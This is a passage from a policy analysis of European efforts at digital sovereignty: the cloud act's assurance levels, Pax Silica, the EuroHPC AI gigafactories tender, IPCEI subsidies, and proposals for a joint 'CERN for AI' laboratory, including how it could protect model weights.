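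The cloud act's most contested part is a system of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies use. The act never defines "sovereign", but the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) in effect define it as a matter of degree.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provider established in the EU, with infrastructure and customer data there | Yes |
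| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, an independent audit, and measures that prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and obedience to foreign sanctions | In principle |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | The same ownership rule without exceptions, and effective European control over the software | No |

The Commission could recognise a foreign country for level 3 only if it found, among other things, that the country has no measures to make providers disrupt their services or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. June's order to Anthropic would make it hard for the United States to pass that test. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* cites the American authorities' power to demand data under the CLOUD Act as another obstacle. It also reports that the Commission expects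 only about 1% of workloads to need level 4.

Under the text before the European Parliament, each member state would have a year after the act enters into force to identify which public activities matter for public order and decide which of levels 2 to 4 each one needs. It would also have to consider using several providers. Public bodies' other activities would need level 1. If a service fell short of the required level, the public body would have up to 12 months to move to another. The Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. Private hospitals and energy companies could make similar assessments, and the Commission could later make these mandatory.

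The criteria cover software and expressly exclude hardware, so a service could reach level 4 while running entirely on Nvidia chips. The exclusion is realistic, since nobody would qualify if the rules required European AI processors, but it means that even the highest level does not protect against a halt in chip deliveries.

The act would also speed up construction. Every country that is adding data centres would designate zones where permits take no more than 12 months. Faster permits would not shorten the much longer wait for a grid connection in Frankfurt.

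The revised Chips Act adds chip design, leading-edge manufacturing and AI chips to the EU's priorities (SEMI Europe, *EU Policy Brief*, 2026). It would limit permitting to 12 months (Jones Day, *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets*, 2026). Permits now take 10–18 months, so a factory that takes at least five years to build would open perhaps half a year sooner. The proposals also include more cooperation with partner countries and a "quality label" for chip regions (w.media, *EU proposes tech sovereignty package*, 2026), but the label would do little for a region without customers.

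The cloud act would require public bodies to encourage the use of open-source software and to share software written for them through a common catalogue. The accompanying strategy, which is not a law, estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission's target for open source is €2 billion over seven years, which averages about 0.1% of that annual spending.

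Parliament debated the package on 16 June 2026, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. Parliament and the Council must agree on both proposed laws, and Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be among the main points of dispute. If the cloud act entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have to finish their first assessments by the end of 2028, and some public bodies would still be moving in late 2029.

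### "Sovereign" clouds from American firms

American providers have responded to European worries with special services. Amazon has built a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, which it runs through German companies. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's. Critics object that Europe still depends on American providers under a new label.

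They are largely right about subsidiaries with American owners. European staff and buildings make unauthorised access harder, but the parent company must still obey American law. Level 2 would require such a provider to show that its owner's government cannot make it enforce foreign sanctions or interrupt the service. It is hard to see how Amazon could guarantee this, though much will depend on what auditors accept. June's order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, so running Fable 5 in Brandenburg would not have kept it available to Germans.

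A European company with an American software licence is in a better position. The US government cannot give Thales orders as it can Amazon, and the servers would keep running if Google stopped sending updates. Security would worsen over the following months, but the company would have time to migrate. The proposed rules reflect this difference. A European-owned service could use American software at level 3 if it had the software audited, blocked remote interference and prepared a migration plan. It could not reach level 4, because the American developer would still decide how the software evolves.

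Defenders of American-owned services also have a fair point. A public library needs protection from ordinary data theft much more than from the US Commerce Department, and a large American provider may be better at preventing such theft. But using the same contract for the library and for military planning would be a mistake.

### Does buying European cost too much?

The cloud act would make public buyers give credit for "Union added value" when they buy innovative cloud services or AI systems. Union added value includes using European software and hardware or doing research in Europe. The explanatory text suggests at most 15 points out of 120, and the act requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive".

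That could still allow a considerable price difference. Suppose price is worth 50 points and a bid twice as expensive as the cheapest gets 25. If an American bid is cheapest but gets no points for added value, an otherwise equal European bid with all 15 could cost 43% more and still tie. In practice, American firms with European laboratories would get some of those points. But in a close contest the criterion would be decisive, however the text describes it.

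There is no good general estimate of how much more European services cost. In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS calls this kind of mechanism blunt and "arguably ineffective" against sovereignty risk. Inside Global Tech expects public bodies to delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, and warns that member states may reach different answers for similar activities. There may also be political consequences. The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025) quotes Zach Meyers, of the think tank CERRE, on Washington's habit of combining complaints about EU technology rules with tariff threats.

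The act addresses the complaint about costs by letting public bodies ignore the assurance levels if compliance would be disproportionately expensive or no suitable service exists. But the relevant articles do not set a threshold, so a ministry that wants to keep its American provider could use the exemption every time.

The extra cost of a European service is better treated as an insurance premium. If the service costs a hospital €200,000 more a year and removes a 2% annual risk of a cut-off, it pays for itself when a cut-off would cost more than €10 million. Losing service in an intensive care unit might well cost that much, but losing the canteen's ordering system would not. This supports requiring different levels of autonomy for different activities over a general rule to buy European.

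### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries initially signed its declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also favour coordinated enforcement to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern", according to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Reducing China's influence over minerals and chips is a central purpose, although the declaration does not name China.

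This sounded like an improvement for countries that had faced chip quotas under the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a reversal of that policy and noted in March that it had no licensing requirement yet.

On 27 March 2026, France prevented the Commission from getting permission to negotiate on Pax Silica. It feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests, with governance centred on Washington, according to Paulic in *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France portrayed it as an attempt to colonise Europe. France denied that it was alone in seeking the postponement and said seven other member states had also asked for clarification (Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026)).

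The Commission had practical reasons to continue. Europe cannot make the chips it needs, and Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own. If more countries followed separately, Washington could set terms with each one individually. To satisfy the doubters, the Commission promised to consult the Council and preserve EU unity. It also said that the declaration was not legally binding and left EU export controls and investment screening untouched, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. National representatives approved participation without discussion on 3 June, the day the Commission presented its sovereignty package.

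The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came nine days later. The EU signed Pax Silica anyway on 23 June (Adnkronos, *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’*, 2026), while the order was still in force. The Commission had joined on the understanding that a joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and it wanted Washington to confirm this. According to Reiners, the Commission's official returned without the guarantee he had asked for.

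Britain was one of the seven original signatories of the declaration, which lists frontier models among the technologies on which partners should cooperate. The US government still refused to exempt Britain from the June order.

Signing the declaration probably makes Europe slightly more autonomous from China, if it leads to new mines and refineries in friendly countries. So far it has given Europe no more protection from the United States. The EU also gives up little formal autonomy by signing, because the declaration is non-binding and can be ignored. The risk is that Europe may fall into habits such as adopting American export controls on ASML's machines before deciding whether it wants them. The dispute over the MATCH Act in November 2026 suggests that the Dutch government, which also signed in June, is still willing to refuse.

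MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement committing them to growth-friendly policies over strict AI regulation. That commitment would be awkward for any government bound by the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining the main initiative without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. Governments often sign non-binding declarations without either, but the lack of debate will matter much more if officials later use this one to justify new export controls.

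## How is Europe pooling computing power and public money?

Europe pools computing power mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with national governments. It is now choosing companies to build up to seven much larger AI gigafactories. Their headline budget is €30 billion, but the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far, and national governments must at least match that. Two other schemes would put public money into companies instead of computing centres.

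### Who pays for EuroHPC's supercomputers?

EuroHPC's board includes the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists about €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, matched by national contributions. A country that wants a new supercomputer offers a site and a computing centre to run it. EuroHPC owns the largest machines and pays up to half of their cost, and the host country and any partners pay the rest. EuroHPC and the national funders divide each machine's time roughly in proportion to what each has paid.

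The JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, western Germany, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal and state governments paid the rest. A climate researcher in Portugal can apply to EuroHPC for time on JUPITER and, if accepted, use it for free. JUPITER was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

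### What the AI Factories do

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with specialists who help researchers and companies use it for AI. Start-ups and small companies get this help free. Europe has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, along with 13 smaller "antennas" that connect users elsewhere to a factory. According to EuroHPC JU, the factories work in fields including health, manufacturing, climate, defence, energy, finance and farming.

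Developers have also trained language models on EuroHPC's supercomputers. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, in Bologna, for help with its first model in 2023. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM, which covers all the EU's official languages, on 400 H100 chips in Barcelona. The Latvian company Tilde used LUMI, in Finland, for a model that focuses on smaller European languages. All three models were far smaller than the leading models of their time.

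The main limit is the amount of computing power. EuroHPC rates JUPITER at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and many projects across all branches of science share it. Some AI factories also lack their main supercomputer. In 2026, EuroHPC was still looking for a supplier for the Dutch factory's machine, according to its *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer*.

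### The gigafactory call

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Most of this was private money that companies and investors had already pledged, and €20 billion was for gigafactories. An informal call for ideas drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes a version of the plan with up to five winners. The formal competition, which EuroHPC opened on 30 July 2026, allows up to seven winners in two lots.

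| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

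Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), member states must at least match the EU money at each site, and several states can do so together. Half of a bid's final score depends on its technical quality, expected impact and finances, a quarter on size and services, and a quarter on the price of computing time after adjusting for chip performance.

Only the three large gigafactories must have the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Press reports often misstate this as at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips at every site. EuroHPC counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s, so a large site could meet the minimum with about 13,800 of them. The 100,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier cost example would count as more than 300,000 H100s, over three times the minimum.

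The EU bases its minimum size for a site on Europe's own machines. According to Council of the EU (2025), the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory has. JUPITER has 24,000, so the minimum is about 75,000 to 100,000. But American developers do not measure their sites against JUPITER, so a site can meet the EU's definition and still be far too small for frontier models.

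### Seven gigafactories and one Texas campus

The seven gigafactories' minimum sizes add up to the equivalent of 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, could hold the equivalent of almost 1.4 million, by EuroHPC's conversion. Its developer, Crusoe, designed eight buildings for up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips each, or up to 400,000 in total, with about 1.2 gigawatts of power across the campus.

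The sites would probably exceed the minimum. Bidders earn extra points for larger sites, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 200,000 for a large one. Together, the sites must have 930 megawatts of power. Lockwood reports that AION, a French group of bidders, plans 288,000 H100-equivalents with 200 megawatts. At that ratio, 930 megawatts would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If everything goes well, all seven gigafactories together would roughly equal one American campus designed before the competition began.

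McNeil reports that the gigafactories will more than double the EU's current computing power, by which he means the public network of 19 AI Factories. At their minimum size, they would add 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 70% of the roughly 850,000 that Europe has in total. The world's stock of 17.1 million will also have grown by the time they are built. If it doubles every nine months, it will grow eightfold in a little over two years, and the gigafactories' 600,000 will be less than half a percent of it.

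### How much money is committed?

Accounts differ widely on how much public money is available. McNeil says the EU is offering €10 billion, and Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) says almost €10 billion is available. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment. The tender documents support the lower figure.

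| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | up to €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states, first phase | at least €1 billion | Required, with some national budgets still to pass |
| EU, next budget (from 2028) | up to €4 billion | Governments have not agreed the budget |
| Member states, second phase | about €4 billion | Indicative |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

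So at most about €2 billion of the €30 billion is firm. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but the July tender left the annex for their individual commitments blank. France separately announced €100 million for a site on French soil, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* explains that a country's pledge lapses if no site on its territory wins. Adding up the pledges would therefore overstate what governments will spend.

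The EU also pays no more than 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. To get the full €100 million in the first phase, a medium site must spend at least €588 million. A consortium that built only the minimum would need about 3,400 Vera Rubin chips. At €50,000 each, as in the earlier example, they would cost €172 million, and the consortium would receive €29 million from the EU. This gives bidders another reason to build more than the minimum.

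### Buying time instead of machines

EuroHPC pays part of the cost of its supercomputers. At a gigafactory, the private consortium pays for the building, the chips and the running costs, and the EU and member states buy computing time over five years. They start paying only after the site has passed a technical audit and opened, so taxpayers will not have paid for any computing time if a consortium goes bankrupt during construction. The guaranteed purchases also help an honest bidder to borrow.

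The public buyers get fairly little computing for a project of this size. A medium site would receive €200 million of firm public money, or €40 million a year. At €2 per H100-equivalent per hour, that buys 20 million hours a year, enough to run about 2,300 H100-equivalents around the clock. Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster at least five times as large.

If used all at once, the same hours would fill a site of 25,000 H100-equivalents for 33 days a year, enough for a serious training run. But the first contract for a medium site sets aside half the time for ready-made AI services, aimed mainly at public offices and small companies. The operator must provide an undivided block of chips for very large training jobs only "on a best-efforts basis". A European laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model would therefore have to rent most of its time commercially.

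### Bidders and deadlines

The known bidders include telecoms companies, builders, cloud providers and public bodies. In Spain, the state technology investor SETT is bidding with Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. Lockwood describes the project as a partnership with Portugal that would start at 54 megawatts and could grow to 179, with a budget of €4 billion. The French cloud provider Scaleway leads AION, a group that includes the chip designer SiPearl and the research institute Inria. German bidders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner.

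In November, Stan (2026) reported a bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Nscale is British, so in practice the rules already allow a partner from outside the EU.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies rarely submit a bid of this size three weeks early. But the Spanish group did seem to be struggling. In September Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

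On 5 November EuroHPC extended the bidding deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 but kept the 3 December deadline for the large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to pass their budgets and submit their commitments.

EuroHPC plans to choose winners in early 2027, and each site has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. That now looks optimistic for the medium sites, because if EuroHPC takes two months to evaluate the bids, as its June slides suggest, it will sign in April 2027, and a site that uses its full 18 months will open in October 2028. The second phase adds as much as a year after new EU money arrives.

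### American chips and foreign partners

Companies from more than 60 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates but not China, can join a bid. The coordinator, which leads the consortium, must be an EU company controlled by EU owners. The site must be in the EU, where staff of the coordinator or the EU-based host must run its critical systems.

KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, wanted EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant or controlling position. The rule on the coordinator partly does this. But a hyperscaler can be an "anchor customer" that rents a large block of capacity, and the services it sells from that capacity may be exempt from the sovereignty and data-location rules. Only the screening of final users applies to the whole site.

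This exemption exists because a new data centre needs large customers immediately, and few European companies could fill one. Still, if Microsoft rented half of a gigafactory in Poland and sold the capacity to Polish ministries, those ministries would be about as dependent on Microsoft as before.

Nearly all the chips will come from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Bidders must plan for European cloud and AI software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

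The tender asks for sites that are "immune from extraterritorial interferences". But on 16 June 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, EuroHPC told bidders in preliminary slides that users of American processors would have to comply with any US restrictions on their use. This condition followed from the EU's trade deal with Washington. A future US order could therefore limit who may use a gigafactory, even though its chips would keep working.

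### Would fewer sites be better?

Five countries want to host the four medium sites: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland. Another five want to host the three large ones: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. EuroHPC expects sites in at least seven member states. A bid that spans several countries can score well on impact if it strengthens more national or regional AI industries.

Critics see this as spreading money for political reasons. A site needs matching money from its own national government, so bids depend on national budgets as well as cheap power. At the electricity prices given earlier, 150 megawatts would cost about €230 million a year more in Germany than in Finland. Over five years, the difference would be €1.15 billion, more than the EU's maximum contribution to a large site. Even with discounts for large users, the difference could use up much of the subsidy.

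Dividing computing power among several sites has advantages. A storm, a grid failure or a local court case cannot stop seven sites at once, and governments are unlikely to pay for a machine that benefits only another country's voters. Seven sites also suit running finished models, because separate copies can answer users independently. Training a frontier model, however, requires one very large cluster, so spending the same money on two or three sites would be better for that purpose.

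Demand is also uncertain. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Public buyers would pay at most €2 billion towards a large site, and only €400 million of that is firm. Private customers must cover the rest, but they can also rent from American hyperscalers, which spend more than twenty times the entire gigafactory budget in a year. Europe's shortage of data centre capacity suggests that customers exist, but they may not be willing to pay European prices. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warns that subsidies could attract "AI-washing" projects that deliver little, as happened in earlier EU schemes.

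### The IPCEI on AI

EU law generally forbids subsidies that distort competition between member states, because rich countries could otherwise outbid poor ones for factories. The EU treaties make an exception for an Important Project of Common European Interest, or IPCEI. Normally at least four member states must take part, and the companies' projects must go beyond what the industry can already do. The results must also benefit companies and countries that receive no subsidy. The Commission checks the plan and can approve much larger subsidies than the usual rules allow.

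Public funding for an IPCEI project is limited to its "funding gap". Suppose a company's AI project costs €100 million and would bring in future income worth €70 million today. No sensible investor would pay for it, but governments may cover the missing €30 million. If the project later earns much more than expected, the company may have to pay some of the money back. IPCEI funding can cover research and the first industrial use of a new technology, but not ordinary mass production.

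Nineteen member states are preparing an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on AI worth over €10 billion. Their draft *Value Chain Description* (2025) was a basis for national calls for projects while they were still negotiating its content. The scheme removes a legal obstacle to subsidies but adds no EU money. Each government subsidises the companies in its own country, so a Latvian start-up can get only what Latvia can afford, even if its idea is better than a German competitor's.

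An earlier IPCEI for cloud services shows that the results can be modest. In December 2023 the Commission let seven member states give 19 companies up to €1.2 billion. European providers' share of the European cloud market has not risen since. It is early to judge a research programme by market share, but €1.2 billion over several years was never likely to do much to Amazon's position.

### A public shareholder

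The proposed Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would have €50 billion to buy shares in technology companies. Unlike subsidies, shares would earn the fund a profit if the companies succeed. With a large enough stake, the fund could also vote against a foreign takeover, which might have kept the Finnish laboratory Silo under European ownership.

The fund would be ten times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund, one of Mistral's investors. It could put €1 billion into each of fifty companies. Europe does not have that many AI companies that could use so much money, so the fund would probably also have to invest in chips, cloud services and other technologies. Mistral's valuation suggests that it would be buying at high prices. Politicians might also press it to rescue failing companies in their own countries. Independent management and a rule that private investors must put in money on the same terms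 would reduce that risk.

### The record so far

EuroHPC delivers working machines, but slowly. In June 2022 it chose Jülich to host JUPITER, which opened in September 2025. In June 2023 it chose France to host a second machine of this class, Alice Recoque. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed Alice Recoque as already deployed, but in November 2026 EuroHPC was still preparing for its arrival in 2027. By comparison, construction in Abilene began in mid-2024, and OpenAI was using the first buildings by September 2025.

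The European Court of Auditors has criticised similar plans. In a 2024 report on AI, it found that the Commission lacked the tools to coordinate national efforts and that EU investment had not kept pace with the world's leaders. A year later it examined the original Chips Act. The Commission controlled only about 5% of the act's €86 billion headline budget and had no power to direct the rest. Intel never built its planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, the largest project the act was meant to attract.

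The gigafactories depend on private investors in much the same way. Their payment model protects taxpayers better than an upfront grant would, but it cannot shield Europe from the effects of delay. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a site that opens 18 months late will have a quarter of its planned share of that capacity, unless its owners use the delay to buy newer chips.

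## What could a joint European research laboratory achieve?

Unlike the gigafactories, a joint laboratory would hire its own researchers and give them computing time. It could probably produce valuable new methods and train models about as large as Mistral's. With the money now on offer, it could not train a frontier model. Seven governments and the Commission launched such a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. Earlier proposals mostly followed CERN's example.

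### How CERN works

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. After the Second World War, no European country could afford the largest particle accelerators alone, so twelve governments signed a treaty in 1953 to build them together. The treaty made CERN an international organisation, so no single government can redirect or close it. It now has about two dozen member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels.

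CERN's members pay according to their national income, but none has to pay more than 25% of the total. If the seven EFAI countries shared a budget of €1 billion a year in the same way, based on their GDP in 2024, Germany and France would both reach the ceiling and pay €250 million each. Italy would pay about €242 million, the Netherlands €125 million, Poland €93 million, Finland €30 million and Luxembourg just under €10 million. With a formula, governments don't have to argue every year over who pays what. Each member also has one vote in CERN's council, however much it pays.

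CERN's largest machines are all at one site, and researchers come to them or analyse the data from home. CERN's founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had written there.

### Which parts carry over to AI?

The financial argument applies well to AI, because a training cluster, like an accelerator, is a large fixed cost that countries can share. A single site also makes sense, because the chips that train a model must exchange data constantly over very fast connections.

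CERN's pace is too slow for AI. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first protons went round it in 2008. AI chips stay competitive for about four years, so a laboratory that planned its machines that far ahead would open with equipment three generations old.

Publishing everything is also easier in particle physics than in AI. The Higgs boson, which CERN's physicists found in 2012, had no commercial or military use, so no member lost anything when they announced it. A model that finds flaws in software has both commercial and military value. An AI laboratory would have to decide what to publish for each project, and its members would have different interests. A country with a strong AI company might want to keep a result for industry, while one without would prefer that anyone could download it for free.

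CERN also has little competition. No company is building a rival collider, and a particle physicist's usual alternative is a university job, whereas an AI laboratory would have to recruit people whom American companies are also trying to hire. CERN spends much of its budget on magnets, tunnels and electronics from companies in its member states, which helps finance ministers defend their contributions. Contributions to an AI laboratory would be harder to defend on those grounds because its largest purchase would be American chips.

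### The "CERN for AI" proposals

European researchers have wanted a CERN for AI since at least 2018, when a network called CLAIRE proposed a large central hub. CFG later worked out the most ambitious version. In 2024 it estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year, which is eight or nine times CERN's annual budget. If the seven EFAI countries split the cost using CERN's formula, Poland would pay around €1 billion a year.

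CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the more detailed plan of 2025, proposes bringing leading researchers together, with excellent equipment and considerable freedom, to build AI systems that people can trust. It cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which attributed Europe's weakness in technology partly to fragmented markets, scattered investment and a shortage of venture capital.

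In its later commentary, CFG narrows the mission to making models interpretable, so that users can find out how they reach an answer; robust, so that they do not fail in unfamiliar conditions; and controllable. CFG argues that reproducible science, reliable defence systems and trustworthy government depend on such models, and that companies under pressure to release the next model have less reason to try new lines of research.

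This is a sensible choice of subject because much of the research is possible on open-weight models, so the laboratory could begin without its own frontier model. But companies work on these properties too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have large interpretability teams that can study their companies' best models, while a European laboratory would need permission to do so.

CFG sees the laboratory as one of several European projects with different jobs. The gigafactories would supply computing power, an EU data strategy would supply training data, and a network called RAISE would support existing research groups. The laboratory would do the work best kept in one organisation, such as research with military uses.

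### Legal form, control and companies

Governments could set up the laboratory in at least three ways. A treaty like CERN's would give the laboratory the most independence, but every member's parliament would normally have to ratify it. A joint undertaking, the form the EU uses for EuroHPC, needs only EU legislation, but the laboratory would have to follow EU rules on budgets, purchasing and often pay. A non-profit foundation under national law is the quickest to set up and can offer market salaries, but it would put a shared laboratory under the authority of one country's courts and legislators.

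CFG wants boards to have both technical and political members and to stop relying on consensus. Majority voting would be faster, but Finland could then lose a vote on a project that uses a Finnish supercomputer, so governments may demand a veto over their own machines. CFG's example of good leadership is Matt Clifford, who helped found the UK's AI Safety Institute. That institute started quickly, but it answered to one government with one budget.

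Relations with companies would be harder. According to CFG, the governments' plan in late 2025 was for the laboratory to hand promising projects over to new companies once "private capital can take over". If the laboratory invented a much cheaper way to train models and gave Mistral an exclusive licence, German and Polish taxpayers would reasonably object. If every European company got the same licence, each might hesitate to spend hundreds of millions on a product that its competitors could copy. If the laboratory's researchers founded a company, an American buyer might acquire it, as AMD acquired Silo. The laboratory could keep a share in each new company and a right to block its sale, though such conditions would put off some investors.

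### Guarding model weights in a shared laboratory

A model's weights are easy to carry away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

A laboratory can make this much slower by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take almost four months, which gives the staff time to notice it. The limit hardly affects researchers who only need to read a model's answers, because text contains very little data.

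The limit does not protect against hardware tampering by an employee, a hacked update or a bribed technician. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and described five levels of protection. The highest is meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states, and RAND thought developers could not reach it without help from national security agencies.

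A multinational laboratory has additional security problems. National authorities carry out security clearances, so a laboratory with seven member countries would rely on seven vetting systems and be about as secure as the weakest one. Europe's public supercomputers also exist to serve outside scientists, who log in remotely from many countries. CFG warns that the laboratory's work would attract spies and thieves and calls adequate security vital, but proposes no specific measures.

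One solution would be to have most researchers work openly at several sites while a small vetted group keeps the sensitive models at a single closed site. But the other members would then depend on the host country. If the closed site were in France, a future French government could refuse to let Poland use a model that Poland had helped pay for. The founding agreement could let every member keep its own copy for emergencies. But each copy would be another target, so countries that want autonomy from one another as well as from the United States have to accept weaker security.

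If the laboratory published its models' weights, it would no longer have to guard them against theft, but it would still have to protect unfinished work and make sure that nobody had tampered with a model before its release. Publication would also let anyone remove a model's safeguards, so it suits a model of proteins much better than one that writes code to break into computers.

### RAISE

Many scientists need much less than a frontier laboratory. A chemist in Ljubljana who wants to predict which materials will make good catalysts needs reliable data, a fairly small model, some computing time and a colleague who understands machine learning. In April 2024 the Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a distributed institute to provide such help. Lahlou (2025) proposes an independent EU Data Foundation, which would look after scientific data for its owners and, under certain conditions,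 let others train models on it. He also wants to unite Europe's research bodies under one name and system of governance so that they are large enough to have influence.

In 2024, the European Commission committed to a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, as Science|Business reported in February 2025. The Commission repeated the plan that month when it announced InvestAI (European Commission, 2025). But at the same event, von der Leyen described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness. The Commission was therefore using the CERN comparison for both a research organisation and a group of data centres that mostly rent out computing time.

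In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE has €107 million from the EU's research programme and operates as a distributed network, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. If it spent all of this on chips at €2 per chip per hour, it could run about 6,100 for a year. The Commission's strategy for AI in science separately sets aside €600 million to give scientists more computing power.

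According to EOC's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*, RAISE is supposed both to develop AI and to apply it to subjects such as cancer and earthquakes. Applying AI to earthquakes requires seismologists, good measurements and whichever model works best, even an American one, while developing AI requires large experiments and a few dozen specialists in one place. A budget of €107 million could help the seismologists a good deal, but would do very little for frontier research. Dividing it between the two would weaken the applied work, which is the part with a realistic chance of success.

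The list of donors shows the same conflict. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge models, computing capacity, software and data to RAISE. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests. A free model from Google DeepMind would help a biologist in Lisbon a great deal, but it would not make Europe more autonomous, and laboratories that built their work around it would find it harder to stop using it later.

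### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is closer to the original idea. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

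The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The gap between €800 million and €1 billion is probably the value of the public computing time. A hundred million chip-hours, the reported allocation for one year, would be worth €200 million at €2 each. But Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments still have to settle exactly what each will contribute.

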